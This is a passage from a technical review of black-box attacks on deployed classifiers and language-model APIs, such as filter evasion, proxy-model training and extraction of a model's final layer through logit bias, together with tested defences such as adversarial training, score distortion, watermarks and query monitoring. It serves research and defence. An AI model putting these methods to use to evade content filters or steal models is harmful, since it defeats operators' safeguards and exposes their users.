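Five years earlier, Bhagoji, He and colleagues had fooled the same company's filters without training a proxy (*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*). They estimated the victim's gradient from its scores, as in the first section's four-pixel example, but used fewer queries by changing random groups of pixels together instead of one pixel at a time.

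The attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images against the NSFW filter, taking about 200 queries and a minute per image. In a separate test, Clarifai's moderation model classified a photograph of a syringe and a white powder as drugs with complete confidence. After 197 queries and changes of at most 16/255 per pixel, it labelled the picture safe with 67% confidence, although the drugs were still plainly visible.

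At Clarifai's later price, 200 queries cost 24 cents. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, needed 1,000 queries per image to bring half of its ImageNet images within about 15/255 of the original, which would cost about $2.40 per success at the same price. The target models were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hiding the scores would have made the attack perhaps ten times as expensive, though still affordable.

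This attack did depend on precise scores. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded their own models' scores to two decimal places, its success rate fell to 28.0% or less, though they had not adapted the attack to the rounding.

They also point out a problem for any company that buys its classifier from a provider. Suppose a website uses Clarifai to check uploads but hides the scores, telling its users only whether it has accepted a picture. Because Clarifai sells the scores to anyone, an attacker can open an account there, use the scores to prepare the picture, and then upload it to the website.

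### A full proxy attack on translation services

The most complete attack on a live commercial system targeted machine translation services. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how Eric Wallace and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, queried public translation services in 2020 and trained a copy on the translations. The copy translated nearly as well as the originals. The researchers used its gradients to find sentences that it mistranslated, then sent those sentences to the real services. Google Translate and Systran changed particular words as the researchers intended, produced vulgar text and dropped whole sentences.

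The researchers saw only the translated text, which is the translation equivalent of a hard label. The companies had trained the victim models on their own data, so this test avoids the main weakness of the 2016 experiments.

However, a translation contains far more information than a class label. If a translator chooses each word from a vocabulary of 30,000, a sentence of 20 words can carry up to about 300 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a label from ten classes. The real figure is lower, because many words are predictable from the others. The result shows that a proxy's gradients can work against a commercial system that hides its scores, but we can't use it to estimate how many queries a similar attack on an image classifier would need.

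### An e-mail filter that leaked its scores

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' e-mail. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security found that the software put its spam scores in message headers, where outsiders could sometimes read them. The researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter and used the copy to work out how to write e-mails that scored well. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry for this case in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019.

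Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how the headers reached outsiders. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter could add its scores and pass the message to the customer's mail server. The server would bounce it to the sender with the scores attached. An attacker could therefore label as many e-mails as they liked by sending them to invented addresses.

Proofpoint rated the problem 3.7 out of 10, a low severity. It said that the score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It added that most customers also used a newer engine whose scoring changed constantly and differed for each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but frequent changes do hinder this kind of attack, because the proxy learns from old answers. MITRE records that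 the researchers got malicious e-mails past the live system, while NIST notes that the demonstration did not lead to attacks by criminals.

The public accounts mention "insights" from the copy but not gradients, though the distinction may not matter much. If a filter adds up a weight for each word, those weights are its gradient, so anyone who learns which words help an e-mail get through has learned the part of the gradient they need.

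Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached their servers. It also said they could remove the score header without affecting the product's performance. The only drawback for these customers was that staff lost a convenient way to see why a message had been caught. Removing the header would not have stopped every attacker, because anyone with a mailbox behind the filter can still get a hard label by checking whether a test e-mail arrives.

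### How language-model providers restricted their interfaces

Larger companies restricted access to scores in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and others recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that doing the same to the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

To choose each word, a language model computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary. OpenAI's interface returned scores for the top few words and let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to any word's logit. The researchers used this bias to push different words into the top few, which let them read the scores of the entire vocabulary. The model's final layer is linear, so enough of these readings determine its weights, up to a choice of coordinates.

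OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One defence the researchers had proposed was to stop customers from using the bias and the scores in the same query. They found that using both together made the attack about ten times cheaper.

An attacker who can't see the scores can raise the bias on a word until the model outputs it instead of its usual choice. A binary search then finds the bias at which the output changes, which equals the gap between the two words' logits. As with a linear classifier, hiding the scores means the attack needs more queries but doesn't prevent it. Image classifiers rarely let customers adjust logits directly, so customers usually can't recover the hidden scores this way.

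### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and others, draws its main evidence for this claim from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to trick people into typing in their passwords. The detector combined several image classifiers and sent uncertain cases to human analysts. According to NIST, the researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. These were the cropped, masked and blurred images mentioned in the first section.

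MITRE adds that the phishers' edits got past the classifier that looks for imitations of a brand's logo, but that other components of the system still caught the pages.

NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. People held up photographs and videos of others, wore masks or used deepfakes. One man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. MITRE describes two people in China who bypassed a tax office's face recognition by hijacking the camera feed, and collected $77 million through false invoices. No one in these accounts trained a proxy of the victim model.

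Since 2025, MITRE has also rated the strength of the evidence for each technique in its catalogue. According to its *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in academic research, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it against a realistic system, and "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. The table gives the ratings for the techniques most relevant here. The rating for copying a model comes from PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, and the others are from July 2026.

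| Technique | Rating |
|---|---|
| Using a public pretrained model as a proxy | Feasible |
| Training a proxy on the victim's answers | Demonstrated |
| Transferring adversarial examples from a proxy | Demonstrated |
| Searching for adversarial examples by querying the victim | Demonstrated |
| Copying a model, for example to avoid paying for it | Realized |
| Altering inputs by hand | Realized |

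The second and fifth rows describe almost the same procedure. In both MITRE's *Extract AI Model* and its entry on training a proxy, the attacker queries the victim model repeatedly and trains a separate model on the outputs. The ratings differ because people are known to have done this to steal a model, but not to prepare adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues may have missed successful attacks, because their 4,600 cases were ones that the detector had marked as uncertain. A good gradient attack tries to make the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless. Such a page would never have reached the analysts, so the sample favours clumsy attacks.

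A proxy makes detection even harder because the attacker prepares most of the attack on their own computer. The operator sees a series of ordinary-looking queries and later, perhaps from another account, a single altered input. MITRE similarly says that attack preparation in general is hard to prevent when it happens offline.

This reply weakens the evidence that gradient attacks are rare, but it is not evidence that they are common. The sceptics also argue that criminals have little reason to use them. A phishing page only has to look right to a hurried victim, so a cropped or blurred logo is good enough and the changes need not be invisible. Computing gradients takes more skill and would bring little extra benefit. It becomes worthwhile when crude edits stop working, or when they would ruin whatever the attacker wants to get past the classifier.

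### Copying on a large scale

Attackers with more resources do train models on the answers of other companies' models. Some use businesses that resell access to language models, a practice MITRE rates as "realized". MITRE cites an Anthropic report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on how customers of these businesses carry out large copying campaigns. The resellers spread queries over many accounts and several cloud platforms and mix them with other customers' queries, which makes a campaign hard for the provider to recognise and block.

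Some of the accounts are stolen. The security company Sysdig found criminals selling access to language models through hijacked cloud accounts, and estimated that misuse of a single model could cost the account's owner up to $46,000 a day. An attacker who uses such an account doesn't pay the prices assumed in the cost estimates in earlier sections.

These campaigns copy a model's abilities, and they show that determined attackers can collect labels on a large scale from providers trying to stop them. They are not examples of the attack that Papernot and colleagues invented, because MITRE's account doesn't describe anyone using the copy's gradients to attack the original.

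### What NIST and MITRE advise

NIST treats copying a model mainly as a step towards other attacks, and expects that preventing it would also help against them. It suggests limiting the number of queries, looking for suspicious ones and designing systems that leak less through physical signals such as electromagnetic radiation, but it does not suggest withholding scores. It warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get around the measures it suggests.

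MITRE recommends giving less detailed answers. Its advice, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, is to show fewer results, use broader classes, round the numbers or apply randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Returning only a hard label is the extreme case of showing fewer results and rounding the numbers.

According to PromptRiskDB, MITRE's reasoning is that less detailed answers make it harder to train an accurate proxy. The controlled experiments support this, but an attacker who wants adversarial examples can succeed with an inaccurate proxy, as the MetaMind test with handwritten seeds showed. MITRE's argument is therefore stronger for preventing model theft than for preventing attacks that use a proxy's gradients. Neither organisation estimates how much protection hiding the scores would give.

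Both organisations recommend query limits, but a limit low enough to stop these attacks would also turn away ordinary customers. The attack on MetaMind used 6,400 labels, and copying Clarifai's NSFW filter took 1,800 queries. NIST says that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A website that checks its users' uploads could easily send that many in a day. Limits on each account also do little against someone who can open or buy more accounts. MITRE's advice to verify customers' identities addresses this weakness, unless the attacker is using a stolen account.

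MITRE also advises operators to log queries and answers, and to watch for patterns typical of transfer attacks and searches for adversarial examples. Logs can at least help an operator discover afterwards that someone has collected enough answers to train a proxy.

Against adversarial examples, NIST names three kinds of defence that have withstood strong attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no small change to a given input can alter its label. All three deal with the model's errors directly, so they don't rely on keeping its scores or gradients secret. However, the first two usually make the classifier less accurate, and formal verification is too slow for large networks.

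## Tests of defences that change the classifier or its answers

To defend against a proxy attack, an operator can change the classifier so that its gradient is harder to use or its mistakes are rarer, or change only the answers that customers receive. Few researchers have tested either approach against a proxy trained on the defended model's own labels. Most gave the attacker either full access to the model or an independently trained proxy, so their results apply only indirectly to an attacker who sees labels.

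### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and three others proposed defensive distillation in 2016. It adapts knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's scores, but here both networks have the same size. The developer adds a constant $T$, called the temperature, to the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defence then takes four steps:

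1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Put the second network into service with the temperature set to 1.

During training, softmax divides the logits by $T$, so the network has to produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual to give confident answers. When the network is deployed, the division is removed but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of a network's logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

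Multiplying the four-pixel victim's weights by 100 has a similar effect. Every label stays the same, but the example image's logit rises from 1.6 to 160, and the probability of "cat" falls to about $10^{-70}$. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability. The 32-bit numbers that networks usually compute with can't represent positive values much smaller than $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, although a step of 0.25 in the right direction would still change the label from "airplane" to "cat".

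In early tests on handwritten digits, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

Four of the defence's five inventors also worked on the proxy attack. Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on digit classifiers trained with the defence at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they used the victim's own gradient, but succeeded at every temperature when they used the gradient of a proxy trained on the victim's labels. The proxy has logits of ordinary size, so its gradient doesn't vanish. In the four-pixel example, the defended and undefended victims return identical labels, so the defence has no effect on a proxy trained on those labels.

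Carlini and Wagner then showed that an attacker with full access can also succeed by using the logits instead of the probabilities. Their attacks produced the chosen wrong label for every image they tried. On digits, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.18, compared with 0.16 for an undefended network. They also broke the defence with an independent proxy, using adversarial examples that the proxy misclassified by a wide margin. Between two undefended networks, nearly all examples transferred once the wrong class's logit was 20 above the others. The margin had to be 40 against the distilled network, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

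Gradients rounding to zero can't fully explain the early results. Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax restores the gradient, and another attack that distillation had defeated then worked again. But the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Other ways of masking the gradient

Defences other than distillation also failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed for each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

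One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of yes-or-no values for whether it is above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on. These values change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged to get its output, but calculated the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the encoding, much as a proxy stands in for the whole model. With changes of about 8/255, this attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

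Masking can still mislead people who test defences. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers that stayed about 80% to 90% accurate under a standard gradient attack, although other attacks could break them completely.

The two ICLR defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

### Adversarial training

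Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, with their correct labels. Ideally, the developer chooses the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker who may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. In practice, the developer approximates this maximum with a gradient attack on the model at that point in training.

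A linear victim with two classes shows how this differs from distillation. The smallest change per pixel that can overturn its verdict is the size of the logit divided by the total size of the weights:

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|z|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

For the four-pixel victim, the threshold is 1.6 / 8 = 0.2. Multiplying the weights by 100 also multiplies the logit by 100, so the threshold stays at 0.2. If adversarial training changes the weights from 2, −1, 3 and −2 to 2, 0, 2 and −1, the example image's logit becomes 1.8 and the threshold rises to 1.8 / 5 = 0.36. A step of 0.25 now fails whichever gradient the attacker follows, because no input within that distance gets the wrong label.

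Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers this way and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The table shows how often the victim misclassified the altered images.

| Change per pixel in training | Change per pixel in the attack | Using the victim's own gradient | Using the proxy's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
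| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Against the victims trained at 0.15, the attacker using the proxy did better than an attacker with the victim's weights, which is the clearest sign of masking. Training had corrected the victim's answers close to each image but left mistakes further away, and the victim's gradient at the original image did not reliably point towards them. The proxy had not been trained this way, so its gradient still did.

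Training at a perturbation size of 0.3 stopped the proxy attack at that size almost completely. The proxy still misclassified 93.55% of the images made with its gradient, but the victim classified nearly all of them correctly. At 0.4, beyond the training range, the victim made errors again, but this time an attacker with access to its weights was more successful than one using the proxy.

The method also has to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Google's prediction service didn't allow this, so the researchers could only add large batches occasionally. The resulting classifier misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits and 100% of those altered with a proxy after six rounds.

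The 1.31% is probably too encouraging a guide to other tasks. It comes from a single-step attack, and Juuti and colleagues more than doubled their transfer rate on digits by using several smaller steps. Digits are also unusually easy to defend. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that turning every pixel fully black or white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training. A black pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.3 becomes black again, but photographs can't be defended this way.

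### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Single-step attacks can generate training examples with little compute, but a network can lower its training loss by changing its gradient so that the attack produces harmless changes, instead of by learning to classify altered images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in large ImageNet classifiers.

One classifier tested was Inception v3, a convolutional network that other researchers had adversarially trained. A single-step attack using its own gradient gave an error rate of 26.6%, slightly above the 22.0% on ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples made with a different network gave 36.3%. When the attacker moved the image a short way in a random direction before calculating the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. The network's gradient was larger on average than an ordinary network's but pointed in a poor direction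 for an attack, whereas distillation makes the gradient vanish.

Ensemble adversarial training addresses this by using other networks, whose weights stay fixed, to make some of the training examples. The network in training can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. The table gives error rates for changes of up to 16/256. The last column shows the worst result from 20 attacks, all made using networks that were not used in training.

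| Network and training | Ordinary photographs | Single-step attack using its own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
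| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, the most damaging transferred attack raised the undefended network's error rate by 24.8 percentage points but the defended network's by only 6.8. The defended network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition. Attackers who had its weights could still fool it with multi-step attacks.

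All the transferred attacks used independent proxies. Tramèr and colleagues state that they did not consider attackers who query the defended network. A proxy trained on that network's labels would approximate its boundary instead of an ordinary network's, so attacks built on that proxy might find mistakes that these 20 attacks missed.

### How robust are the best classifiers now?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that use access to the model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset.

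| Dataset and permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best ordinary classifier on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack raises the error rate from 6.4% to 24.7%. An attacker with a proxy knows less than one with the model's weights, so these figures should also hold against proxies unless the model masks its gradient. By comparison, attacks using label-only proxies in tests by Beetham and colleagues fooled undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers 55% to 73% of the time, with changes of only 3/255.

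This protection makes the classifier less accurate for honest users. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from architecture. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of accuracy of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker defences.

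All three models in the table combine adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after training that removes small variations in the network's internal features. *MeanSparse* introduces an attack that takes this step into account, but tests it on a small CIFAR-10 network, not on the large models that lead the rankings.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and later work has improved ordinary accuracy more than robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trained classifiers to match the internal features of an image generator. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 95.13% accuracy on ordinary images and 72.03% under attack. One of the ImageNet models reached 76.30% on ordinary images and 56.42% under attack.

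More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a CIFAR-10 model with 74% robust accuracy whose developers used 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They extrapolate that reaching the plateau at about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many. Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead, but Huang and colleagues note that these often slow the classifier down considerably or do worse in attack tests.

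These figures apply only to changes within the stated limit. Athalye and colleagues warn that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against other kinds of change. The phishers in the previous section, who cropped and blurred logos, kept to no such limit.

### Altering the scores but keeping the top class

Retraining a classifier takes a lot of computation, so many defences change only its answers. The simplest defence rounds the scores. Tramèr, Zhang and others studied prediction services in 2016 and found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not hinder the attack that solves equations for the victim's weights, but rounding to two or three weakened it. Rounding to two places also disrupted Bhagoji and colleagues' score-based attack.

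Other defences return deliberately wrong scores. Lee and colleagues, whose 2018 experiments with random images were described earlier, distort the probabilities but keep the most likely class in first place. They reported that this could increase the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of up to 64. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed prediction poisoning in 2020. For each query, the service estimates how the true scores would change a proxy's weights. It then looks for false scores, within a set distance of the true ones, that would change the weights in as different a direction as possible. One version keeps the top class unchanged.

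Suppose the service gives the four-pixel victim's example image an airplane score of 51% instead of 83.2%, and the attacker's proxy currently gives it 95%. The slope for the airplane logit is 0.95 − 0.832 = 0.118 with the true score and 0.95 − 0.51 = 0.44 with the false one. The false score therefore pulls the proxy nearly four times as hard, towards being unable to tell airplanes from cats. An attacker who trains only on the label "airplane" is unaffected by the false score.

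A defence that keeps the top class therefore does not hinder an attacker who uses only labels, like the one in the 2016 tests on MetaMind and Amazon. At best, it leaves an attacker who wanted the scores with only the labels. Lee and colleagues accept this, and describe their defence as forcing the attacker to discard the probabilities. Its maximum benefit is the gap between score-trained and label-trained proxies, which ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 35 points in the controlled comparisons.

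ModelGuard, a defence published in 2024, addresses a more capable attacker who knows that the service distorts its scores and tries to reconstruct the originals. It chooses answers that reveal as little as possible about the true scores. The ModelGuard paper reports that earlier distortion methods did poorly against such attackers. However, if the defence leaves the top class unchanged, the attacker can still use the label.

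Returning only labels gives the same protection as returning false scores, without misleading anyone. A customer who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer, as the phishing detector did, needs scores that reflect the classifier's actual confidence. False scores may leave that customer worse off than having no scores.

### Giving some customers the wrong label

To take something from a label-only attacker, a service has to change labels. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the wrong label 20% of the time, chosen afresh for each query. An attacker can send the same image several times and keep the more common answer. For three queries, the majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

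$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The table shows how quickly the noise averages out and what it would take to label as many images as the attack on MetaMind used.

| Queries per image | Majority answer is right | Queries for 6,400 images | Cost at $1.20 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 6,400 | $8 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 19,200 | $23 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 32,000 | $38 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 57,600 | $69 |
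| 15 | 99.6% | 96,000 | $115 |

The attacker may not need to repeat queries. Training fits a fairly smooth function to many images, so random errors on neighbouring images also tend to cancel. With two equally common classes, a label that is wrong 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, so the attacker needs roughly 3.6 times as many labels to learn as much. With ten equally common classes, the information falls only from 3.3 bits to about 2.0. Customers who query once also get a wrong answer 20% of the time.

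Random labels are even worse for a service that acts on them. A content filter with this error rate would accept one in five unaltered forbidden pictures. Someone who uploaded the same picture ten times would have an 89% chance of getting it through at least once.

Randomness inside the classifier has a similar weakness. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws to attack defences that randomly transform each image. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness when the classifier is in use, because attacks designed for them have often broken them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation.

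The operator can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by using a secret formula to calculate it from the exact pixel values. The same image then always gets the same answer. But the attacker can still average over near-copies of the image by changing one pixel by 1/255 in each, which almost never changes the true label but produces a new random error. To prevent this too, the formula must give similar images the same noise.

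A noise transition matrix can do that. It is a table whose entry $M_{ij}$ gives the share of class $i$'s probability that the service moves to class $j$:

$$\tilde p_j = \sum_i p_i M_{ij}$$

Dong-Dong Wu and others proposed this as a defence against copying in 2024. They train the matrix against a simulated proxy to damage the copy as much as possible while keeping the service useful.

Suppose the matrix moves 20% of the airplane probability to "cat" and moves none of the cat probability. The airplane probability of the four-pixel example image falls from 83.2% to 66.6%, and the image keeps its label. An image with an airplane probability of 60% falls to 48% and is labelled "cat". It gets that label every time a customer submits it, and so do the slightly altered copies an attacker submits. Averaging the answers cannot recover the true label because they all contain the same error.

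But a fixed rule amounts to a new classifier with a slightly different boundary, which a proxy can learn. In this example, the service returns "airplane" only when the true airplane score is above 62.5%. The new boundary is parallel to the old one, so a linear proxy fitted to the altered labels has the same gradient direction, and a step of 0.25 turns the example image into a cat under either rule. The defence barely hinders the attacker, and honest users get wrong answers for every airplane that scores between 50% and 62.5%. A matrix for many classes can distort the boundary more, but doing so usually causes more wrong answers.

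The rule helps most when the operator keeps the true labels for internal decisions and sends customers the altered ones. If the service itself acts on the altered labels, the attacker needs to fool the altered classifier, which is the one the proxy has learned.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* proposes that the service give misleading predictions for images unlike its training data, on the assumption that attackers rely on such images. The paper reports that this lowered a copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5%. This trade-off is much better than with random noise, but it depends on distinguishing attackers from ordinary users. Attackers are harder to detect if they have suitable photographs or an image generator that can produce them, and an honest user with an unusual photograph can be mistaken for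 an attacker. An attacker who can recognise the objects can also discard labels that are obviously wrong.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a set of unusual inputs that the owner has trained the victim model to answer in a particular way. If someone else's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. Proxies often fail to learn older watermarks, because the attacker's queries never include anything like these inputs.

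In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the special inputs by shrinking ordinary images from four classes and tiling them into a single picture. They train the victim to assign this picture to a class that an unmarked model would be very unlikely to choose. A proxy that learns the ordinary classes then tends to learn this response as well. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it a set of these pictures and treats the model as a copy if it gives the chosen label for more than 20% of them. Independently trained, unmarked models gave that label for none of the pictures.

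The watermark carried over to proxies trained with the 2016 attack, even when the attacker saw only labels. The proxies gave the chosen answer for 86.90% of the special pictures on a clothing dataset, 77.10% on CIFAR-10 and 31.50% on CIFAR-100. Seven of nine earlier watermarks scored below 20% in the CIFAR-10 test. The watermark changed the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

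Hiding scores can make copying harder to prove, because a proxy trained on labels picks up less of the watermark. In the CIFAR-10 test, the watermark success rate for *DeepTracer* was 82.05% when the attacker had scores and about five points lower with labels. For MEA-Defender, an earlier watermark, the rate fell from 80.12% with scores to 54.50% with labels.

Yang and colleagues also tested attempts to remove the watermark from a copied model, and it generally survived as long as the copy remained useful. The watermark helps an owner against a competitor who sells access to a stolen model, but it doesn't prevent anyone from computing the copy's gradients. Someone preparing adversarial examples can keep the copy on their own computer, where the owner can't query it.

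## Tests of defences that monitor queries

An operator can also monitor customers' queries without changing the classifier or its answers. Two patterns may reveal an attacker. An attacker training a proxy sends many images chosen to locate the classifier's decision boundary, and these may be distributed differently from an ordinary customer's images. A boundary attack requires thousands of slight variations of one image, which ordinary customers rarely send.

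### PRADA and the distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA to detect proxy training. It measures the distance from each new image a customer submits to the nearest of that customer's stored images with the same label. For an honest customer, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution.

The 2016 proxy attack produces a spike in the distribution of distances between queries. It makes each synthetic digit by changing each of the 784 pixels of an earlier one by 0.1, so the new image lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the old one, or less if some pixels are already fully black or white. Thousands of queries therefore have similar distances.

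Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely the remaining values follow a normal distribution. The statistic is at most 1, and PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold the operator has chosen. The last three columns of the table show how many queries each attacker made before the alarm.

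| Victim and threshold | False alarms | 2016 attack | Attack towards random classes | Older attack with random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 120 | 130 | 5,560 |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 430 | Missed | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | Missed | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one test | 430 | 440 | 5,020 |

The attacker's first 100 digit images and 430 traffic-sign images were real seed images, so PRADA detected the 2016 attack almost as soon as the attacker began sending synthetic ones. By then the attacker had only the seeds' labels, though a well-tuned proxy can learn a lot from those.

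The attack that PRADA missed takes large steps, and the distances between its queries happened to resemble those between real photographs of traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.94, PRADA caught the attack but raised many false alarms in a test that the table leaves out. This test imitated a car's camera with 207 series of 30 photographs, each series showing one sign as the car approached. PRADA raised false alarms because photographs within a series are much more alike than photographs of different signs, so their distances don't follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not suit every service.

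### Ordinary photographs and many accounts

PRADA detects artificial spacing between images, which an attacker can avoid by sending real photographs. In roughly two thirds of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, the attacker had real images of some kind, though some also generated variations of them. A pretrained proxy reached 82% fidelity to a CIFAR-10 classifier using 1,000 ordinary photographs. The classifier's operator would have seen 1,000 different pictures of animals and vehicles, as they would from an honest customer.

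An attacker who does use synthetic images can hide them among others. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten extra queries for every useful one. For the 2016 attack on digits, hiding 1,600 useful queries would take 14,274 extra ones. At Clarifai's price of $1.20 per thousand, this would raise the cost from about $2 to $19. The real cost could be higher, because they only calculated the distances the extra images would need and did not make the images. Several simple ways of making them failed.

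PRADA also examines each customer separately. An attacker who spread the MetaMind attack's 6,400 queries over 64 accounts would send 100 from each, too few for PRADA to run its test. The operator could pool all customers' queries, but 6,400 unusual images added to a million from honest customers would make up only 0.6% of the total and hardly change the distribution.

### Near-duplicate queries

Boundary attacks are harder to disguise because they require near-duplicate queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) trained a network to convert each image into 256 numbers that change little when the image is rotated, shifted or brightened. For each new query, their detector calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average falls below a threshold, the service bans the account and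 clears its history. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images, sent in random order, would raise an alarm.

In tests, two attacks that used only labels and aimed for a chosen wrong class always succeeded eventually, but the Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms per image and NES, which estimates gradients, set off 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one alarm every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a rule that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, attacking a single image takes hundreds or thousands of accounts.

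Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, argue that attackers can easily get more accounts. Their detector, also called Blacklight, compares each query with earlier ones from all customers, and refuses to answer near-duplicates instead of banning anyone. Comparing one photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on their server, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

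1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes many small changes.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for digits and large photographs) and converts each run into a number with a hash function. Even slightly different runs give unrelated numbers, and a secret ingredient stops attackers from predicting them.
3. It keeps the top 50 numbers as the image's fingerprint.
4. It flags the image if more than 25 of the 50 match an earlier fingerprint.

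A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, less than 0.7% of them, so nearly all of the fingerprint stays the same, whereas two unrelated photographs have almost entirely different fingerprints.

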